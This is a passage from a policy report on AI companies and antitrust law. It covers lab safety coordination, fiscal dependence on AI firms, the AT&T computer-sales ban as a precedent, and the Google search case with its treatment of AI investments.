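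Labs can already cooperate in many ways. Felstead listed several in an earlier paper, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, and sharing computing power for safety work. None of these requires a lab to hold back a product, although labs would have to avoid revealing prices or release plans. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

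The government could make the limits clearer. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, according to the American Action Forum. Most antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned of "a long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

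Guidance in a letter from the Justice Department doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it couldn't have prevented the four consumers from suing.

State law might offer more protection. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Federal courts have long accepted restrictions on competition that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. Supervision would make state authorisation safer than a simple exemption, provided the state had officials who understood frontier models. But labs could choose the most accommodating state.

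Felstead would prefer Congress to require labs to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. A law would also bind labs that refused to join a voluntary pause, and a public official would decide when labs could resume. Amodei's later proposals for legislation also rely on government power, but Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to act.

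In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether the companies should get their exemption. The companies' failure to get it quickly is modest evidence against Zingales's loop, because leading labs had asked for it together and officials had publicly ridiculed the request. The narrow bill's broad support suggests that the companies may do better when they ask for less, or when they talk about China.

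### If AI companies paid most of the taxes

AI companies could also gain political power without spending anything on politics, if governments came to depend on them for revenue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a version of this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares advanced AI to oil in countries whose rulers live off oil money and have little need for a productive population.

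The argument's premise is that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. In 2025 individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax only about a tenth. If AI replaced most workers, wages and the taxes on them would shrink. If the profits went to a few AI companies, those companies would have to pay for most of what the government did. Politicians would then lose far more money by upsetting an AI company than by neglecting voters.

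Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year. In one case, 20 million workers pay $4,000 each, and thousands of companies pay the other $20 billion. In another, workers pay $20 billion in total and four AI companies pay $20 billion each. No single worker or company in the first case can do much damage by leaving, but in the second, one AI company can threaten to remove a fifth of the government's revenue by moving abroad. It wouldn't need to bribe or even lobby anyone, because the finance minister could work out how much the government would lose.

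Fiscal dependence on AI would be most dangerous in a concentrated market, because the number of taxpayers matters as much as the industry's share. If 500 companies paid the same $80 billion, the government would still depend on AI but not on any one company.

The argument treats revenue as a major reason governments serve voters, but elections are another. People who have no job and pay no tax can still vote a government out, and pensioners have plenty of political influence in most democracies. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Political scientists disagree about how often oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that it does, whereas Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), found no such effect when they followed countries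 over long periods.

A government that can collect $80 billion from AI companies also has considerable power over them. It can tax their sales to local customers, which makes moving their head offices abroad less useful, or own shares in them. It is also far from certain that AI will replace most workers or that a few companies will keep the profits. If competition drives down the price of AI, much of the gain will go to the people and businesses that use it, and governments can tax them instead.

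Still, Norway's governments needed citizens to staff the state even when oil paid for it. If a country automated its army and civil service as well as its factories, voters would also lose the protection that comes from the government needing their work.

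## AT&T, the monopoly barred from selling computers

In 1956 the American government barred American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), the country's telephone monopoly, from selling computers. AT&T was then the largest private company in the world by assets, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor, on which modern computers depend. The company stayed out of the computer business until the 1980s. The ban is probably the closest American precedent for limiting a dominant company's access to a new general-purpose technology, although it covered only one kind of access, the right to sell.

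AT&T and its subsidiaries formed the Bell System, which had 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Western Electric, another AT&T subsidiary, made more than 90% of American telecommunications equipment. Bell's telephone companies bought all their equipment from it, so a rival manufacturer would have had almost no buyers, even for a better telephone.

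### The 1949 lawsuit and the letter AT&T wrote

The Justice Department sued AT&T under the Sherman Act in January 1949. It wanted Western Electric separated from AT&T and split into three competing manufacturers. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and to license its patents.

AT&T's best defence was that the armed forces needed it. Bell Labs had helped develop radar during the Second World War, and the Bell System ran Sandia National Laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. Harold Greene, the judge who later oversaw the company's breakup, describes the lobbying in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1982), using records from a congressional investigation. In June 1953 the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told AT&T's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to the counsel's memo. The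 secretary of defense then sent Brownell a letter, drafted by AT&T, which said that splitting off Western Electric would disrupt critical defence projects.

The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. AT&T kept Western Electric, more because the government had come to depend on AT&T than because of any argument about competition.

### What the 1956 decree banned and what it left alone

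*Western Electric and the Bell System* (Iardella, 1964), a company handbook for new managers, reprints the decree in full. With a few exceptions, the decree limited AT&T to communications services whose charges were open to public regulation. Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that Bell companies used. AT&T also had to license its patents to anyone who applied. Nearly everyone could use the existing patents for free and later ones for a reasonable royalty.

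AT&T gave up little that it already had. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that AT&T would sell Westrex, a maker of film sound equipment with sales of $16 million a year. AT&T itself was worth $14 billion. According to the Federal Judicial Center, AT&T's managers didn't consider the loss of the computer business very significant at the time.

Bell Labs could still build and use computers under the decree. The manufacturing clause covered equipment made "for sale or lease", and no clause restricted what Bell Labs could build, buy or program for its own use. The decree also exempted experiments with new communications services and all work for the federal government.

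| Activity | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs writes software for its own researchers | Yes | There is no sale or lease |
| Western Electric builds a computerised exchange for a Bell telephone company | Yes | The exchange provides telephone service |
| Western Electric builds a computer for the army | Yes | Government work is exempt |
| AT&T runs a bank's payroll on its computers | No | Payroll processing isn't a regulated communications service |

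Computers spread through the telephone network under these rules. By 1981 they helped transmit signals and keep the company's accounts, as Biunno (1981) noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, a ruling on what the decree meant. Judge Biunno rejected the idea that the decree limited Western Electric to its 1956 products, because that would have ruled out electronic exchanges and optical fibre.

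Unix is the best example of what AT&T could still do. It is an operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware and lets other programs run. Ken Thompson wrote the first version at Bell Labs in 1969, on a Digital Equipment Corporation minicomputer, and developed it further with Dennis Ritchie. Bell Labs' patent department was an early user, preparing patent applications on it. During the 1970s, other Bell staff used Unix for research and to help run the telephone network. None of this broke the decree, because the Bell System was writing software for its own use.

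AT&T couldn't easily build a software business around Unix. It licensed the source code to universities for a small fee, and to some companies for more, but offered no support and did little marketing. The decree's compulsory licences were for patents, so the decree probably didn't oblige AT&T to share software. But AT&T had little to lose by sharing a product it couldn't properly sell. Researchers elsewhere improved Unix, and the University of California, Berkeley distributed its own version. Once AT&T was free of the decree, it began to market Unix as a commercial product.

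The ban therefore affected who profited from Unix, but AT&T could still use it freely. That did little harm, because a telephone company with a better operating system mostly runs a better telephone network. An AI lab, however, can use its best models internally to build better ones. A ban on sales alone would not stop this feedback loop, which is why some proposals would limit internal deployment directly.

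### What happened when Bell's patents became free

The decree made 7,820 patents free to use, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. About 58% of the freed patents were used mainly outside telecommunications, in industries where AT&T didn't compete. This let Watzinger and colleagues compare the effect of the licences in a market AT&T controlled with their effect elsewhere.

They measured innovation by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. The lawsuit might have changed what Bell chose to patent, so they used only patents from before 1949. They matched 4,533 of these with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same year, technology class and number of citations before the lawsuit.

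From 1949 to 1954, the two groups of patents were cited at almost the same rate. Bell's patents were cited more often starting in 1955, a year after AT&T offered to license them as part of a settlement. The gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

Over the first five years, the licences increased other companies' follow-on innovation by 17%. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. Follow-on innovation did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. The journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also finds a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Manufacturers could now copy Bell's technology, but Bell's telephone companies still refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made.

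The close match before 1955 makes these results fairly convincing. Citations are a rough measure of innovation, though, partly because patent examiners add some of them. It is also hard to separate the effects of the licences and the ban. A start-up making electronic instruments in 1957 could use Bell's patents for free and knew that Bell couldn't become its competitor. The same licence might be worth much less if the patent owner could enter the market a year later, as an AI lab usually could.

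### A smoke alarm and the Computer Inquiries

The decree treated communications and computing as different businesses. That made sense in 1956, when people took their work to a computer. By the late 1960s they were sending data to distant computers over telephone lines. Over two decades, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, held three proceedings called the Computer Inquiries to work out where one business ended and the other began.

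The first ended in 1971 with a rule that large telephone companies could offer data processing only through a separate company. The decree still kept AT&T out. The second, which ended in 1980, distinguished "basic" services, which carry information, from "enhanced" services, which also process it. AT&T could now sell enhanced services, as well as terminals and other equipment for customers' premises, but only through a fully separate subsidiary. The subsidiary needed its own officers, staff, marketing and software. It couldn't own transmission lines, and it had to use AT&T's network on the same terms as its competitors.

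The Justice Department thought AT&T would violate the 1956 decree if it obeyed the FCC. AT&T risked punishment either way, so it asked the court that had issued the decree to settle the matter. In September 1981 Judge Biunno ruled that there was no conflict. He reasoned that the new services counted as regulated communications because the FCC still had authority over what AT&T charged for them, even if it relied partly on competition to keep those charges reasonable. AT&T could now enter much of the market it had been barred from, although the text of the decree had not changed.

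Biunno used the example of a smoke alarm to show how awkward the boundary had become. A telephone company could offer an alarm that called the fire station, but perhaps not one that only made a noise.

In 1986, at the end of the third inquiry, the FCC dropped its requirement for separate subsidiaries and chose accounting rules and equal-access requirements instead. It had decided that the costs of separation outweighed the benefits.

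### The 1982 settlement

The Justice Department had sued AT&T again in 1974, this time over telephone service as well as equipment. The two sides settled in January 1982, when the trial was nearly over and about 350 witnesses had testified. AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones in 1984. It kept its long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The settlement also cancelled the old decree, so AT&T could now sell computers.

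Greene had to decide whether that was safe. AT&T still took about 77% of long-distance revenue, but he thought its power over other markets had come mainly from the local networks. Rivals had needed those networks to reach their customers, so AT&T could give them worse connections. It could also use local telephone bills to subsidise its other businesses. AT&T would be unable to do either without the local companies.

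Greene made one exception and barred AT&T from publishing news and other information electronically over its own lines for at least seven years. Electronic publishers were few and small, and most had no good alternative to AT&T's network. Even a short delay could make their news worthless. He also worried that one company might come to control much of the country's news.

The regional companies had inherited the local monopolies, so most of the new restrictions fell on them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) barred them from providing long-distance service, providing information services and making equipment. A company could have a restriction lifted if it showed there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the market it wanted to enter.

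Greene removed two restrictions that the Justice Department and AT&T had agreed on. He let the regional companies sell telephones and publish the Yellow Pages, because their local networks gave them little opportunity to harm competitors in either business. California had also warned that losing the income from the Yellow Pages would add $2 a month to telephone bills.

The regional companies were soon back in court. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Greene, 1987), Greene considered motions to remove every remaining restriction on their lines of business. He let them carry services such as stored messages and alarm monitoring, but not supply the information itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Eases Restrictions on Bell Firms*. He kept the bans on long-distance service and manufacturing. In 1988, days after a further ruling eased the limits on information services,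 he said strict controls were still necessary because the companies were engaging in "anti-competitive" practices, according to the newspaper's *Regional Phone Firm Curbs Must Remain, Greene Says*. Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

### Why the ban on computer sales held, and what it cost

AT&T stayed out of the open computer market for about 25 years, partly because regulators already oversaw its charges and could examine its accounts. Officials could usually tell whether AT&T was allowed to offer a service by checking whether its price was subject to regulation. They were much worse at controlling the telephone monopoly itself, as FCC officials admitted, and Greene called the relief the government won in 1956 "patently inadequate".

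The ban was also easier to apply because selling computers was a separate and visible business. AT&T would have needed salespeople, contracts and customers, and IBM would have noticed. The ban became hard to apply only when ordinary telephone equipment began to process data.

Both decrees let the Justice Department inspect AT&T's records and interview its staff, and let either side ask the court to interpret, change or enforce the terms. The court overseeing the first decree rarely had to act and dealt mostly with patent licences. Greene was much more active, and the 1982 decree let him issue orders without waiting for anyone to ask.

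AT&T's consent may have mattered as much as any of this. The company gave up a business it had barely entered and kept Western Electric in return.

The ban deprived computer buyers of a potentially strong competitor to IBM, which dominated the market. It also led Bell Labs to shift its research towards telecommunications, the only business open to its owner. Watzinger and colleagues find, however, that extra innovation by other companies outweighed the decline in Bell's own. In 1982 almost nobody objected to letting AT&T make computers, and Greene expected its entry to bring new products and better services.

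It is hard to say how much buyers lost, because AT&T did badly once it was free to compete. It bought the computer company NCR for more than $7 billion in 1991 and spun it off five years later after heavy losses. But it might have done much better in the 1950s, when the market was young. Telephone customers probably lost the most, because the decree left AT&T's control of equipment and local lines intact for another 28 years.

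### Applying the same tools to AI

Several researchers want to apply structural separation and utility rules to AI companies. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that AI's supply chain is concentrated both within layers, such as chips and cloud computing, and across them. Their earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warns that such concentration can discourage investment, harm users and threaten national security. Narechania and Sitaraman favour the rules that American governments have long applied to railways, telephones and electricity, including a duty to serve all customers on fair terms.

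The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* describes several forms separation could take. Governments could bar cloud companies from the market for models or make large technology companies sell their cloud businesses. They could also keep model developers out of other AI markets or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers.

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek proposed that competition authorities limit vertical integration so that newcomers could still enter. If one or a few companies dominated anyway, regulators would treat them like public utilities, requiring reasonable prices, equal access for customers, and standards for quality and safety. Vipra and Korinek saw less need for competition policy on models behind the frontier, where they expected intense competition. Since then the frontier has become competitive too, which weakens the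 case for controlling prices now.

#### Separating cloud computing from models

This proposal most resembles the AT&T case. Renting out computers and selling models are separate businesses with separate contracts, so a court could tell whether Amazon was still doing both. Cloud companies that sell their own models also have much the same conflict of interest as AT&T had.

However, the bottleneck is weaker than AT&T's was. A long-distance company in 1982 usually had to go through one local network to reach a given customer, while a lab can choose between several clouds. Separation could also reduce competition among the leading labs. Google DeepMind is one of only three, and it relies on Google's chips and money. If a court cut it off from both, OpenAI and Anthropic might lose a serious rival.

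#### Separating models from applications

Keeping labs out of the market for applications would be much harder. ChatGPT is a model with an application around it, and OpenAI can move a feature such as web search or memory between the two. A regulator would face Biunno's smoke alarm problem with almost every new release.

An equal-access rule would avoid some of this. The 1982 decree required the regional companies to give all long-distance carriers connections "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. Suppose the fictional Larkfield sells both a model and an accounting program that uses it. Under a similar rule, Larkfield would have to offer competing accounting programs the same model, at the same price and on the same day. A regulator could compare the terms without deciding what counts as an application. But the rule would not cover a model that Larkfield kept for its own researchers.

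#### Setting prices as for a utility

Price regulation would need an agency with detailed knowledge of the labs' costs, and no such agency exists. The traditional method could also encourage the wrong behaviour. Under rate-of-return regulation, which applied to AT&T,

allowed revenue = operating costs + r × B

where B is the value of the company's plant and r is the return that regulators permit on it. Suppose Larkfield owns $100 billion of data centres and r is 10%, so it may earn $10 billion a year. If it buys another $50 billion of chips, it may earn $15 billion. If it can raise money at 7%, the extra chips cost it only $3.5 billion a year, leaving a gain of $1.5 billion even if nobody needs them.

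The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962. A telephone company that responds to it builds too many exchanges, which mostly wastes money, but a lab would accumulate compute, the input it most needs to pull ahead of its rivals. A regulator could avoid this by capping prices directly, but would have to keep revising the caps because the cost of a given capability falls so quickly.

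#### Compulsory licences

The results of the Bell licences suggest that sharing technology helps most where its owner doesn't control access to customers. A compulsory licence for a leading AI model might help makers of medical software or robots a lot, but it would be less help to a new chatbot that Meta kept off WhatsApp.

The 1956 decree also shows how a government could limit the risks of sharing. Besides patent licences, AT&T had to provide manufacturing drawings and specifications, but only to licensees based in the United States and free of foreign control. Any federal agency could restrict what AT&T handed over for reasons of national security. Similar conditions might work for some AI models, but they would be harder to enforce if licensees received the trained parameters, since one leak would let anyone copy the whole model.

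#### Getting the authority in time

A court gained continuing authority over AT&T only after the Justice Department sued and AT&T agreed to a settlement. Each of the two lawsuits took about seven years. A lab doing research at twice the normal speed would make about 14 years of normal progress in that time. American judges have also been reluctant to break up technology companies recently, and being far ahead of competitors isn't illegal. Congress could instead give an agency the necessary powers in advance.

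Labs would probably resist much harder than AT&T did, because they already regard automated research as central to their business. AT&T's managers gave up computers when they thought computers hardly mattered to the company.

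## Google's search monopoly and the attempt to bar its AI investments

In November 2024, the US Justice Department asked a federal court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies and bar it from buying more. The court had already ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in web search. The department dropped the request less than four months later.

AI was already very important to Google's main business, unlike computers at AT&T in 1956. But the proposed ban covered only stakes in other companies, chiefly Anthropic, and would have left Google free to develop its own Gemini models.

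### How Google kept its monopoly

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in August 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta's decision on remedies, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. Half of all American searches went through defaults that the contracts covered, and another 20% went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded themselves.

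Each default brought Google more searches, which helped it learn which results people wanted. Better results and more advertising revenue helped it pay for the next round of defaults. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and on phones it reached almost 95%. Microsoft's Bing had 1.3% on phones, so it received far fewer of the rare queries that are hardest to answer.

Google violated antitrust law through its exclusive contracts. This later limited what Judge Mehta could do about AI, because a court has to fit the remedy to the violation.

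### The demand to sell and the retreat

The November 2024 proposal would have barred Google from investing in "any company that controls a search access point or an AI product", according to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments*. The Justice Department saw AI companies as likely challengers to Google in search. If people began asking chatbots questions instead of searching Google, Google could use any stakes it held in chatbot companies to profit from the change or try to slow it.

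GZERO Media's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI* put Google's investment in Anthropic at $3 billion, for a stake of about 10%. *The New York Times*, citing court filings, reported in March 2025 that the stake was 14% and carried no voting rights or board seat.

Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that a "forced, expedited sale" could lower its market value and make it harder to raise money, as MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* reported. It also argued that weakening Anthropic would give its much larger rivals more market power, the kind of harm the lawsuit was meant to repair.

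An example with invented numbers shows how a forced sale could hurt an AI lab's fundraising. Suppose investors value a lab at $60 billion and it wants to raise $5 billion more. The new investors get 5/65 of the company, or 7.7%. Now suppose a court first gives the owner of a 10% stake six months to sell. Few buyers can afford $6 billion of shares in a private company, so the stake sells for a quarter less, and other investors then value the whole lab at $45 billion. Raising the same $5 billion now takes 5/50 of the company, or 10%. The existing owners are left with a smaller share, but the lab still gets its money. The damage would be much worse if new investors stayed away.

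On 7 March 2025 the plaintiffs gave up the demand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cites evidence gathered since the demand was made, pointing to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", but doesn't specify those consequences. The plaintiffs were still worried that Google would use its capital to influence AI companies, so they asked for 30 days' notice before Google invested in one or formed a partnership with it.

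Donald Trump had become president in the meantime. Mintz reads the retreat as the first concrete sign that Trump's Justice Department would scrutinise AI less closely than Joe Biden's. This is plausible, but the department still wanted Google to sell Chrome and stop paying to be the default search engine, so it hadn't become lenient towards Google in general. It probably retreated on AI investments because it was concerned about harming American AI companies.

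Anthropic objected to the notice requirement too. The Justice Department was willing to let it file a friend-of-the-court brief but not submit evidence (MediaPost, *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*). *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (Perlman, 2025) reported in April that Mehta had denied Anthropic's request to provide input. In court papers the following month, Anthropic said the requirement would be a "significant disincentive" and would probably deter Google from investing in smaller AI companies at all (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*).

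The second objection is less convincing than the first. Companies routinely give notice of large mergers, and 30 days is a short wait for an investment of several billion dollars. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in keeping a rich investor happy.

### What Mehta decided about AI

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 talked almost entirely about generative AI. Mehta rejected Google's argument that the court couldn't regulate AI products because they were outside the markets Google had monopolised. In the Microsoft case two decades earlier, a court had extended its remedies to new technologies that worked much like the products the company had suppressed and that might weaken Microsoft's monopoly. Mehta thought chatbots fitted that description because people use them to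 look things up.

His decisions on the main requests were as follows:

| Request | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts, including those for Gemini | Granted | Google could otherwise repeat the same conduct with AI |
| Share search data with competitors, including AI companies | Granted in part | Google's data advantage came partly from the illegal contracts |
| Sell Chrome, and possibly Android later | Refused | Google hadn't used either to impose the illegal restraints |
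| Stop paying for defaults | Refused for now | Phone makers, browser developers and consumers could suffer |
| Stop favouring Gemini in Google's own products | Refused | The court hadn't found this illegal, and AI rivals do the same |
| Give notice of AI investments | Refused | The case involved no unlawful acquisition |

Under the ban on exclusive contracts, Google can't require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to get Google's app store, and it can't stop a partner such as Samsung from also offering a rival chatbot such as ChatGPT. It also can't make payments for including Gemini depend on keeping it for more than a year. Google had started to loosen its terms before Mehta ruled, telling three Android partners weeks before the hearing that it would no longer enforce restrictions on rival AI assistants.

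The data remedy gives AI labs access to search data and results, which they may find harder to get by themselves. Chatbots often look up facts in a search engine before they answer, a technique called grounding. OpenAI had asked Google for a grounding partnership, but Google declined. Google now has to give "qualified competitors" part of its search index and some data on how people use its results. It also has to sell them search results and search ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own.

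The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, which accompanied the final judgment, settled which competitors qualify. A competitor must meet data security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in or with the search market. It must prove this again every year. Google had asked for the annual check because a company might otherwise collect the data and then abandon its plans. Mehta also limited the AI provisions to products for which answering a wide range of questions is a main function. The plaintiffs' wording would have covered the AI features in Gmail and Google Photos.

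How much the data will help rivals is uncertain. One study that Mehta discussed estimated that Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on from 23.5% to 24.8%, and Bing's market share by only about one percentage point. The study covered desktop computers, where Bing is already about as good as Google, so the gains on phones could be larger. But as with Bell's telephone equipment patents, rivals also need a way to reach customers, and that stays difficult as long as Google can pay to be the default search engine.

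Google's economist warned that making Google share data would discourage innovation, because rivals could copy Google's improvements and Google would gain less from making them. Mehta took the warning seriously and narrowed the data that Google has to share, but he also thought competition in AI would force Google to keep investing.

### How AI weighed in Google's favour

Mehta thought the case for banning Google's payments was sound, but he refused mainly because a ban would harm others. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing the money could put it out of business. Google might even have benefited from a ban. If Apple had kept Google as its default because it was the best search engine, Google would have had the same traffic without paying Apple, which it had paid an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

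The growth of AI made Mehta more comfortable with this decision. During the earlier trial, investors had avoided companies that tried to compete with Google in search. By 2025 they were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI companies, some of which could offer a different way to find information. Mehta hoped that Google would no longer be able to outbid everyone if a better product appeared, and he was wary of handicapping Google in a competitive new market. He said he would reconsider the payments if competition didn't recover.

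Much of the testimony that AI was highly competitive came from Google's staff and an economist it had hired, although the head of ChatGPT agreed. Usage figures showed a very concentrated market. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025, about 70% of the total for the six chatbots it listed. But Google wasn't the leader, so these figures support the view that it had failed to extend its search monopoly directly into AI.

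Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that Mehta overlooked Google's existing customers. None of its AI rivals had nearly as many, and Google was adding AI to every product it owned. The court record partly supports this. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, already had 1.5 billion users and had increased American searches by 1.5 to 2%. But an Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

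Mehta may well have been right about chatbots but too hopeful about search. ChatGPT's success shows that a new company can attract hundreds of millions of people despite Google's defaults, but not that anyone can now compete with Google for the searches chatbots handle badly. In 2025 these included shopping searches, which bring in much of the advertising money.

### Why the notice requirement failed

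Mehta rejected the request for notice of AI investments, which was all that remained of the proposed ban, because Google's offence had involved no acquisition or joint venture. A court can stop a company from repeating its violation in a related form, but it can't use the case to prevent every other violation the company might commit.

The same reasoning would almost certainly have led him to refuse to make Google sell its AI stakes. To force a sale, plaintiffs must meet a stricter standard by showing a significant causal connection between the illegal conduct and the company's market power. Google's shares in Anthropic had nothing to do with its contracts with Apple and Samsung, so the Justice Department gave up a demand it probably couldn't have won.

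Mehta noted that the requirement would in effect have extended existing merger rules to deals below their threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025. But those rules mainly cover assets and voting shares, and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so the requirement might also have revealed some very large investments.

### The appeals and three failed break-ups

The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) called Mehta's ruling the most significant American antitrust remedy against a technology giant since the Microsoft case. Neither side accepted it. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision to let Google pay for default placement, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argued that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's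 anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

Google wants the court to overturn the verdict itself. In October it argued, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), more than six years after the lawsuit began.

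Google and the enforcers were also still arguing about how to carry out the remedies. In October 2026 Google told the trial court that the enforcers wanted measures beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Mehta's judgment lasts six years, and he expected setting up a technical committee and data-sharing systems to take the first. The federal government, the states and Google each choose one member of the committee, and those three choose two more. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the committee doesn't depend on the company's invitation.

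Google avoided a break-up in a second case. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, found that the company had illegally monopolised parts of the technology that places advertisements on websites. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its advertising exchange. In a decision that became public in September 2026, Brinkema ordered Google to open up the technology but let it keep the business. The department praised the order and did not rule out an appeal (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*).

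Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counted this as the third failure in three attempts by the Justice Department and the FTC to break up a major technology company. The other company was Meta, which the FTC wanted to separate from Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a judge found that the FTC hadn't proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and others, so he didn't have to consider a break-up. The FTC's appeal was pending in August 2026, when business groups urged the court to reject it (Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial.

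Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the government lost the Meta case for a different reason from the other two. But in both the search case and the Meta case, the market changed a great deal between the complaint and the decision, and the judge gave weight to the newcomers. This is reasonable if the newcomers are real competitors. But AI is among the fastest-moving markets, so an AI company has a good chance of being able to point to newcomers by the time a judge rules.

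### Reviews of stakes in AI labs

Regulators can also examine an investment in an AI lab without waiting for the investor to break the law elsewhere. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids buying even part of a company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. But when the FTC looked at the big investments in AI labs in January 2024, it used its power to demand information for a study, which does not involve that test.

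Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used merger law, which requires it to establish that a merger exists before asking whether the deal harms competition. One company must have gained at least "material influence" over another's policy, or moved from that to a greater degree of control. At the time, the target also had to have British turnover above £70 million, or the deal had to create or increase a combined share of at least 25% of some market.

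| Review | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CMA, Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | The deal met neither size test | No merger investigation |
| CMA, Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence | No merger investigation |
| FTC staff, all three partnerships, January 2025 | Possible risks to competition | A report, but no enforcement action |
| CMA, Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not gained control | No merger investigation |

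The FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), was the most critical of the four. It warned that the partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it costly for labs to change cloud providers, and give investors sensitive information about the labs. It didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Britain's CMA never assessed whether the investments were harmful. It did assess Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, which it treated as a merger. It cleared the merger in September 2024 because it found Inflection too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

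The Amazon decision shows that a size test can work badly for AI. Anthropic's British sales were too small for a merger review in 2024, but two years later the company was worth $1.5 trillion. A regulator that measures a lab by its current sales will miss most investments made when they are easiest to undo.

### When a monopolist funds its rivals

Anthropic's first objection raises the difficult problem that a lab may need a monopolist's money to compete with it. Google helped fund Anthropic, which became one of the two strongest competitors to Google DeepMind. A ban intended to keep Anthropic independent could instead have left it without enough money to compete.

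The best reply is that a lab needs capital but doesn't necessarily need it from the monopolist. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by early 2025, far more than Google. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion, and a year later Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anthropic could probably have replaced Google's $3 billion. But nobody could be sure of that in February 2025, and a less successful lab might have found no other buyer.

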